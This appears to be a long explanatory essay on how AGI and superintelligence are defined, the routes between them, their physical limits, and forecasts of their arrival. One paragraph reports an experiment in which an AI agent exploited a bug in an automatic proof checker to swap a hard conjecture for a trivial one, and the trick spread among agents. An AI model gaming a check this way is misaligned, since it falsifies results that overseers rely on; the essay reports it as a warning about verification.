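AlphaZero and AlphaFold outperform people using methods that no person could carry out, so high performance does not require a human method. But enough methods of this kind would not necessarily produce a general intelligence. For AlphaZero, for example, Silver and colleagues used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

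The procedure also needs conditions that most work lacks: exact rules for simulating what happens next, a clear result, and an enormous amount of cheap practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, whereas companies developing self-driving cars have spent years and billions of dollars collecting experience on the road. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, doesn't need to be given the rules because it learns how its environment behaves, as Hamara and colleagues explain. It still needs plenty of practice and a clear measure of success.

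Someone could try to build a general system by combining a thousand narrow ones, each superhuman at one task, with a program that passes each request to the right one. This collection would be very useful, but it would fail at any task that none of the systems was built for, unless some part of it could work out how to do new tasks. If it included an agent that could study a new problem and train a suitable system, the whole might be general, but the generality would come from the agent rather than from the narrow systems.

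By contrast, the mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that were already broad. Claude Fable, which helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, is a language model that can also write software and hold a conversation. Its success shows that one system can combine wide competence with superhuman results, at least in a field where a computer can often check the answers.

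## How superintelligence differs from AGI

Superintelligence and AGI cover roughly the same range of tasks but differ in how well a system must perform them. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AGI" for a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. A superintelligence does virtually all cognitive tasks far better than people. This definition doesn't specify in what way it must be better, or whether it must outperform an average person, the best specialist in each field or an entire organisation.

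### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Its performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the EA Forum's glossary. Today's companies and scientific fields already do things no individual could, but they don't qualify because they are themselves current cognitive systems. A collective improves when it adds members or organises them better, and it is strongest at work that can be divided into parts.

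A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares the difference between it and humans to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee, for example, presumably could not prove a theorem even if it had a thousand years.

The three forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do on its own, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others.

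Someone who had built an AGI could try to get speed superintelligence by running it faster, or collective superintelligence by making copies of it. Quality superintelligence is harder to get, because it requires a kind of thinking that the original AGI could not do.

### Beating an organisation

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard than outperforming any one person. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with only the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must do so on virtually every kind of task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

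Limiting the human comparison group to the technology of 2010 prevents a paradox. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on "what humans can do" keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues assume that a group with only 2010 technology could not do this within ten years.

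They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They reject it for two reasons. It could set the bar much higher, because people might still add something useful to AI systems long after those systems had surpassed any human organisation. It also encourages the mistaken idea that people would no longer matter, although they would still have to decide which results were worth having.

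Another problem with the test is that human help can be useless simply because humans are too slow, even if the machine is not especially clever. If a task allows a hundredth of a second for each decision, a thousand human advisers add nothing to a mediocre program. The test measures whether people can contribute under given conditions, which is only loosely related to how intelligent the system is.

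The adopted definition is also hard to apply. Testing a system against it would require assembling 20,000 experts for ten years, without access to anything invented since 2010, and repeating the exercise for every kind of task. Genewein and colleagues admit that such a benchmark would be completely impractical and that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they had one, particularly if they gave it only mundane work. Their definition is more useful for indicating how large a gap they mean than for deciding close cases.

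### What 200,000 person-years can hide

If 20,000 experts work for ten years, they put in 200,000 person-years. Two thousand human-level copies of an AI, running 100 times faster than people, put in the same total in one year. But equal totals do not guarantee equal achievement, as a comparison with a third team shows, so the copies may not meet the standard even though they finish sooner.

| Team | Person-years | Most thinking one member can do in sequence | One-month experiments possible in sequence | Pairs of members |
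|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 experts, ten years | 200,000 | 10 years | 120 | 200 million |
| 2,000 copies at 100 times human speed, one year | 200,000 | 100 years | 12 | 2 million |
| 200,000 copies at human speed, one year | 200,000 | 1 year | 12 | 20 billion |

Some work has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before. If a proof needs 30 years of sequential thought, the fast copies can finish it in under four months. The experts and the 200,000 slower copies would run out of time, although all three teams have the same total thinking time.

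The advantage reverses when the work depends on experiments. A cell culture that takes a month to grow takes a month however fast the scientist thinks, and the wait would feel like more than eight years to a mind running 100 times faster than ours. Suppose a project needs 60 such experiments, each designed using the results of the one before. The experts finish in five years, and neither team of copies finishes in one year. The fast copies might use the waiting time to design better experiments and so need fewer, but only up to a point.

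Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. The 2,000 copies have a hundredth as many pairs of members to coordinate as the 20,000 experts, and they can share what they learn much faster than people can. But copies of one system may all overlook the same thing, which is less likely among experts with different training and habits.

The largest difference is in the quality of the work. AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it has median human ability, so the copies would do 200,000 years of ordinary work, compared with 200,000 years of expert work. If a problem requires an idea that no member could have alone, more hours may not produce it, though they sometimes do because members can build on one another's partial results, as scientists have for centuries. Whether that would be enough depends on the problem and can't be judged from the total person-years.

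### Four borderline cases

AlphaGo is the easy case. Genewein and colleagues exclude it, as Bostrom's definition does, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

An AI that performed at expert level in every field, but no better, would be harder to classify. It would be expert in more fields than any person, and it could combine ideas from fields whose specialists never meet. But it would only match a good cardiologist at cardiology. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between what they call AGI and ASI. Under the terminology used here it is an AGI, because it is not far better than people at virtually all tasks, though its results might soon make the distinction unimportant in practice.

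Whether a million copies of one AGI would count as a superintelligence depends on what they achieve together. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and they find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems running far faster than people would be one. But they treat it as an open question which tasks large groups do better than their members. A million copies running at ordinary speed might transform software testing, where the work is easy to divide, but hardly help with a problem that needs one long chain of reasoning.

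The last case is a group of people whose tools keep improving. Researchers who direct AI agents in 2026 can do things that no team could have done in 2010. If their organisation outperformed 20,000 experts from 2010 tenfold, the combination of people and machines would reach the level that Genewein and colleagues set, though their definition is meant for an artificial system. It might still be unremarkable compared with other organisations of its time. A claim that something is superhuman should therefore specify both a comparison group and a date.

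### Does AGI have to come first?

On the usual view, AI advances along a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, rises to it, later equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", far beyond that total. On such a scale, a system has to pass through human level before it becomes superintelligent.

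Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even this would not require the system to resemble a person at any stage. A machine could reach an overall level equal to a human's by being much better at some things and much worse at others. They also reject the scale itself, as they reject any single score for intelligence.

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, accepts one part of the usual view, that people may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. But she denies that strict AGI, which would match the ability profile of a normal human, has to come first. She doubts that any designer would weaken a chatbot's superhuman abilities to satisfy a definition. If developers fix the weaknesses of such systems and keep the strengths, the systems could surpass humans without ever having a humanlike ability profile. Schneider worries that people waiting for a humanlike machine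 as a warning sign will not notice superintelligence developing.

Schneider is right about strict AGI, but most definitions of AGI set a minimum that a system may exceed. On those definitions every superintelligence is also an AGI, so superintelligence cannot come before AGI. The two could still arrive together. Suppose a system far surpasses every expert but cannot store new memories, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. It is not an AGI under a definition that requires human-level performance in every broad ability. If an engineer then gave it a memory better than any person's, it would go from falling short of AGI to being superintelligent in one step. Under the definition by Genewein and colleagues, which requires median performance on *most* tasks, it would have been an AGI all along.

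The usual view is more convincing as a claim about causes. On this reading, an AGI would build a superintelligence by improving its own design.

### Many services instead of one mind

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes that causal claim. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a document, designing an aircraft or proving a theorem. Each service takes a request and completes a bounded task. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still do nothing but turn one text into another.

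A fixed list of services, like any collection of narrow programs, would fail at tasks nobody had foreseen. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. When a client needs something new, development systems interpret the request, propose designs, and build and test a product. He calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do everything people want from an AGI, although no single system could do it all.

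Intelligence can mean the ability to learn or competence at a task. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. People who have one usually have the other, but Drexler notes that an expert could still solve problems brilliantly after taking a drug that blocked new long-term memories. In AI, one process can do the learning and produce a system that performs tasks without learning anything more.

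Drexler applies the same idea to AI research, which consists of tasks such as inventing training methods, designing chips and writing tests. None of these tasks requires universal competence, and if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. AI could therefore speed up its own development through many separate tools, without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler expects highly capable services to exist before AGI agents. He thinks this process could also produce such agents, but that they would add little value.

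Drexler's argument shows that superintelligent abilities need not belong to a single mind, but not that they could exist without generality. He accepts that an integrated, extensible set of services would itself be general AI. Anyone who counts only single systems as AGI would say that superintelligence had arrived first, while anyone who counts the whole collection would say that both had arrived.

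Events since 2019 support parts of Drexler's account. Most language models do stop learning when training ends, as his separation of learning from performance suggests. But he thought that translation, theorem proving and aircraft design could readily run on substantially distinct systems, and a single language model now handles many such tasks. Developers have also found more value in agents than he expected. Genewein and colleagues explain that human feedback is slow and expensive, so a system that needs less of it is cheaper to use, which creates pressure to build agents.

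### The advantages of a digital mind

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at human level, at least if one counts groups of systems, because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. A model can read several books in seconds. Better hardware lets it think faster or consider more possibilities at once, and its working memory can far exceed a person's. It can also move to a new computer. Each human specialist takes years to train, but an AI specialist has to be trained only once. Its owner can then copy it with all its experience, pause it and restart it. Identical copies can also share the adjustments each makes as it learns.

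Bostrom's figures, as *Superintelligence 5* reports them, suggest how far hardware could surpass the brain in speed. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. These ratios do not translate directly into speed of thought, because nobody knows how many electronic steps are needed to match one neural step. Brains may also keep an advantage in energy use, since analogue computation could in principle be more efficient than digital.

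### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might get from human level to superintelligence. Developers can pursue all of them at once, and progress on one may help the others.

| Path | How it would work | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Shortage of good data; cost of chips and energy; diminishing returns |
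| New methods | A different kind of model or training | Discoveries get harder; a good idea may show its value only after expensive trials |
| Groups of AGIs | Many systems divide the work and combine their results | Cost of running them; growing effort of coordination |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Slow experiments and chip production; difficulty of measuring progress |

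The case for scaling starts from the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same work to about a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would increase effective compute ten billion times, enough to run more instances than there are people for every AI instance running today.

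Spending may not keep growing so quickly. Even without that growth, the cost of a fixed job would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. But lowering the cost of today's abilities does not by itself create new ones. If every equal step in ability needs ten times more computing than the last, even exponential growth in computing yields only steady progress.

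Developers may run out of high-quality text to train on later this decade. One remedy, similar to how AlphaZero was trained, is to have a model use extra computation to improve its answers, then train the next model on the improved versions. This should work best where there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

New methods could fix weaknesses that scaling does not, such as the inability to keep learning after training. They are also the hardest path to forecast, because describing the decisive idea in advance would require already having it.

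Groups of AGIs could become more capable even if individual systems stop improving. They could organise themselves as a company, with one system directing the others, or as a market in which they buy and sell services. An AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. At present, groups of AI agents gain mostly by working in parallel. Human societies also gain from specialisation, but it is unclear how much near-identical systems can benefit from it.

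Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, suggests that systems trained on human concepts may recombine them without being able to form fundamentally new ones. This could hinder every path to superintelligence that relies on human text. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it learned from just as much text, but only from the time before Newton.

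The intuition is plausible, but the comparison is unfair. People got from medieval physics to relativity by building telescopes and clocks, making measurements and arguing about the results for more than two centuries, not by rereading medieval books. A fairer test would let the model run experiments too. If it then succeeded, the obstacle would have been a lack of experimental evidence rather than an inability to form concepts. This need for evidence would still slow the development of new concepts.

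### How far AI is speeding up its own development

Recursive improvement could be the fastest path, and the mathematics shows why its speed is so uncertain. Suppose AI ability doubles in a year, and each doubling makes research so much faster that the next takes half as long. The doublings then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The total never exceeds two years, so on paper ability becomes infinite within that time. More generally, if the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then for any r below 1 the whole infinite series takes

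T / (1 − r)

If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. If r is above 1, progress slows down. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI makes research easier more quickly than research gets harder. No real process reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually, but they say nobody knows when.

The loop already operates in a weak form. Drexler cites programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people had to define the search space. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly proposes and revises programs. It found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks perform constantly, and improved the design of chip circuits. AI also writes research code and produces training data for later models.

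AI's effect on the pace of research is harder to measure. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over a long period, and by a newer estimate about sixfold a year for modern models. These estimates come from different methods and kinds of task, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that progress has accelerated. The number of researchers and the money for experiments have also grown, so even a real acceleration would not show how much AI had contributed.

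The share of research tasks that AI can do is an equally poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and writing code and 40 waiting for training runs. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, a little less than half the original time. If AI does that part instantly, the project still takes 40 days. To reduce the time further, AI would have to shorten the training runs or reduce the number needed. The most informative measurement would therefore be the time from one real advance to the next, along with the computing power each advance used.

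Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A physicist in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* gives a smaller example. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, required little more than attaching a few wires. Within years, a publishable result could require stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the surface they rested on.

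Artificial researchers might overcome this rising difficulty. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months 18 times as many of them could be run at the same cost, enough to offset half a century of rising difficulty. This is a strong reason to take recursive improvement seriously, but it applies only to the thinking involved in research. Eighteen times as many researchers would also want to run more experiments, which compete for the same computers.

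Another commenter in that discussion, PhilGoetz, doubts that greater numbers help much. He compared four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell between 1800 and 2000 about as fast as the number of scientists rose. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. But lists of great discoveries tend to include only a limited number from each period, which would produce the same pattern even if science had sped up enormously.

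Fast improvement also requires a quick, reliable way to tell what counts as an improvement. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), described by Genewein and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to check results. Checking is harder in AI research, where a higher test score may not mean a better system, so a self-improving process could spend months getting better at the wrong thing.

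### What a superintelligence could not do

No amount of intelligence removes physical limits, although some are remote. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt device could in principle erase more than 10²⁰ bits a second. The speed of light would become a constraint sooner. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would seem like nearly seven seconds to a mind running 100 times faster than ours, so a very fast superintelligence spread over several continents would have trouble working as a single mind.

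A superintelligence would still need time, energy and materials to build things. Its predictions would also be limited, because no measurement is perfectly precise and small errors grow in systems such as the weather. If the errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days. Better reasoning could make fuller use of the measurements but could not supply the missing information.

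Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. Neither people nor a superintelligence could compute an exact Legg-Hutter score, and some problems, such as playing chess perfectly, seem to require computing that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

Such results are a weaker guide to practical ability than they appear. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because a good approximation of perfect play is enough. Theory rarely shows in advance how good an approximation can be, and for many problems the only way to find out may be to discover an approximation and run it. The known limits therefore do not settle whether a superintelligence could stop ageing or restore the climate.

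## What forecasts of AGI and superintelligence predict

A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what has to happen by then. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and does not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it. Benaich does score old predictions, which is possible when they state their conditions, and he judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Because "AGI 2027" states no conditions, neither side would be wrong in late 2027 if a supporter pointed to the theorems AI has proved and a critic to the jobs it cannot do.

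### The events behind the dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then becomes part of widely used products, and finally it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

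Forecasters who talk about "AGI" or "advanced AI" usually have one of these events in mind:

- *Human-level performance:* machines do most or all tasks at least as well as people.
- *Automation of all occupations:* machines can do every job.
- *Automated AI research:* AI does nearly all the work of developing better AI.
- *Economic transformation:* AI changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
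- *Superintelligence:* AI is far better than people at virtually everything.

A single term can refer to two different targets. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform humans at every task. In their chapter on definitions, they use it for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier to achieve.

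### One survey, two dates

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. The researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a median date of 2116 for a 50 per cent chance of the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

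These answers are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to use the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider only what would be feasible. The change from "tasks" to "occupations" therefore seems to have moved the answer by decades. Perhaps people who think of a nurse or a judge notice difficulties that they overlook when they think of tasks in general.

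The answers were also unstable, since a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. All four forecasts are now outdated, because the respondents had seen none of the models that led to the claims of AGI in 2026.

### Newer forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). For the April and May 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event to forecast was that more than half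 the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date, on the same condition, was 2047. Headline writers tend to leave out the condition, but with it included, the median expert's views imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80) and even odds only in the late 2050s.

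Forecasters on the platform Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Their median answer to Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was about 2070 in 2020 and October 2033 in October 2025. It was still 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, but had moved to November 2030 some time after mid-May. A separate Metaculus question, will_aldred and Barnett (2023), *When will we have transformative AI?*, had a median of May 2040 in February 2026, seven years later than the AGI median at that time.

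| Event | Forecaster | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, 2026 | September 2027 |
| AI that can replace the programmers at an AI company | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | 2028 |
| General AI | Metaculus, 2026 | November 2030 |
| Transformative AI | Metaculus, February 2026 | May 2040 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI better than most professionals at desk work, if it happens before 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 |
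| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Definitions explain part of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the panel. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform has to use conditions it can check, which are narrower and therefore easier to meet than the general idea of AGI. But the Metaculus question includes a robot test, while the panel's forecast excludes physical work, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will progress.

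No forecaster has yet built a record of accurate predictions about AGI, and some early forecasts were wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Sarma and colleagues describe an old pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. Researchers surveyed in 2023 said 2047 and experts surveyed in 2026 said 2050, both 24 years away. The Metaculus forecast doesn't fit this pattern, because it has moved from fifty years away to about four.

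Short-range forecasts of scores on specific benchmarks can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AGI or superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in one survey with the actual results. The median forecast for a test of machine-learning research was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Forecasters were too optimistic about a test of repairing software, where the median forecast was 88 per cent and the result was 80.9 per cent.

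More recent forecasts have instead mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were the most pessimistic, experts were less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The expert panel shows the same tendency. In April 2026 the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR already reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are also too late, though a programming test cannot show by how much.

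### Would GPT-6 Astra settle a forecast?

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Comparing the model with a forecast's rules gives a more definite answer. The AGI question on Metaculus, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, requires a single unified system to meet four conditions.

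| Condition | Would Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine | Unknown; the published evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment | No published demonstration |
| Score at least 75 per cent in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, in a broad set of exam questions | Very probably; several models averaged over 86 per cent by 2024 |
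| Solve at least 90 per cent of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt | Very probably |

Astra's published results therefore do not settle the question. They do not cover the long conversation or the model car, which have little to do with why people were impressed by Astra or doubted it. A later model could fail to settle the question for years merely because nobody had connected it to a good robot. A model could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most jobs.

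The case that Astra qualifies looks weaker under the expert panel's definition. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, and no published result compares it with leading professionals in every desk occupation. But the panel's members will decide by vote, and they may interpret "every occupation" strictly or loosely.

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posted by the Metaculus user casens (2021), is the best-known forecasting question about superintelligence. It requires a system that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can learn to do so within a week. The system may design other machines to do the work. The tasks include physical ones such as sport, and Astra is far below this standard. In the same month OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, but the proof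 is not evidence that Astra has superhuman ability. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found it and that Astra only formalised and checked it.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose a broader test for the bet they made in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer searching questions about a new novel; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
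| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. Using ten entirely separate systems for the tasks is not allowed, though some tailoring is. The judges are to consider what is feasible with modest resources, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody has tried it.

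Astra's published results are directly relevant to only a few of the tasks. It did very well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but these are much smaller than commercial video games. It formalised the Navier-Stokes proof, but the bet's suggested test requires formalising twenty papers out of twenty. It scored 74.1 per cent in software engineering, which is high but still short of reliably bug-free code.

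The pass mark of eight tasks out of ten is demanding because three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. An AI that did all of the other seven would still fall short. Marcus and Brundage agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality, but doing those seven would be too, since hardly anyone could do them all. Brundage offered 10-to-1 odds, which make sense only if he was about 91 per cent sure of winning. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters gave him a 17 per cent chance.

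### The time between AGI and superintelligence

The interval between AGI and superintelligence needs its own forecast, because someone can be confident that AGI is near and have no idea how quickly superintelligence would follow. On casens's question, the median interval was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in the later 2026 figures, with the middle half of the forecast running from about 8 months to almost ten years. The October 2025 median was 22.4 months for a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means a system that only answers questions. Forecasters expected this easier milestone to follow AGI about ten months sooner.

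The 28 months are counted from *weak* AGI, which Metaculus defines by a separate and easier set of conditions. Adding them to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's median date for general AI. Yet a system that could match the best humans at every task could certainly assemble the model car that the general AI question requires. Medians do not strictly add up, and a different group of people answered each question, but combining these figures into a timeline puts the events in the wrong order.

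Forecasters who agree about how the technology will develop can still report different intervals between AGI and superintelligence because they define the terms differently. Suppose AI matches the median person on most tasks in 2027, overtakes leading professionals in every desk job in 2031, beats the best human at everything in 2032 and beats large organisations in 2036. A forecaster who uses the easier definition of AGI and the harder definition of superintelligence would report an interval of nine years (2027 to 2036). One who uses the harder definition of AGI and the easier definition of superintelligence would report one year (2031 to 2032) and might call it an intelligence explosion.

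A question on Manifold, another forecasting platform, leaves the definition of AGI to its users. They forecast whether the site will declare superintelligence within six months of declaring AGI, and monthly polls decide when AGI has arrived. The polls don't define AGI, except that a weak version need not handle physical objects. When the question opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. If users grow more reluctant to say "AGI" as they get used to capable machines, the measured interval will shrink even if the speed of progress doesn't change.

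### What growth in computing cannot date

Forecasts based on computing power seem to avoid such problems because they start from measurable quantities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through cheaper computing (1.5×), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×). The first two multiply to 3.75, close to the observed fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. Researchers measure the gain from algorithms by how much less computing it takes to match an earlier result, such as that of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

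The last factor is the least certain. With the newer estimate of 6, the product is 22.5 a year, and after five years the two estimates differ by a factor of 32. Researchers measure this factor by finding how much less computing they now need to reproduce a result that some system has already achieved. It therefore cannot be used to work out how much computing a result that no system has achieved would need, and most forecasters think no system has achieved AGI.

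Forecasters who use growth in computing to predict when AGI will arrive have to guess how much computing it requires, and they often start from an estimate of the computation in a human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it 80 per cent likely that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much, so the top of the range is a hundred million times the bottom. Crossing that range takes eight years if computing grows tenfold a year, or about thirteen if spending stops growing and the rate falls to fourfold. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates in 2020 to reach a median date of about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, analyses that put newer trends into such models give dates around 2030. They add that nobody has shown that as much computing as a brain uses would be enough for AGI.

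### Does disagreement show that AGI is near?

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that people disagree more about a definition as they get closer to the thing defined, and that this does not make the thing meaningless. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on the website LessWrong, illustrates the idea with people who live far from New York and plan a holiday there. They easily agree to buy plane tickets to New York, but as the holiday approaches, they find that some meant the state and others the city, or that they want to see different shows. "New York" was still a perfectly good description when they booked the flight.

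The post also treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI is close. A sceptical reader commented that, by the same reasoning, disagreement about what the second coming of Christ will be like would show that it is imminent. The objection is fair, because people can disagree about the details of something that is far away or will never happen. The travellers know they are near New York because they can look at a map. For AI, the corresponding evidence is what systems can do, and that evidence would be just as strong if everyone agreed on a definition.

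Irving's own, weaker claim survives this objection, but the policy researcher Helen Toner raises a different difficulty. AI progress is uneven, so a system can meet one definition of AGI years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly, from the level of a preschool child to that of a graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. "AGI" can still indicate a general direction, as "New York" did for travellers going to different shows, but it is poorly suited to forecasting a date.

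Marcus denies that there is much disagreement to explain. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he maintains that the definition of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time and that other people keep changing the criteria. His 2023 definition requires an intelligence that is flexible, general, resourceful and reliable. This names the qualities a system needs but not how much of each, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a system qualifies. To bet on it, Marcus needed ten tasks and a panel of judges.

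### The forecast of under one per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that "transformative AGI" had a 0.4 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. They were entering a contest whose organisers defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems, including robots, already working on a large scale for less than $25 an hour. They reached their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

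| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
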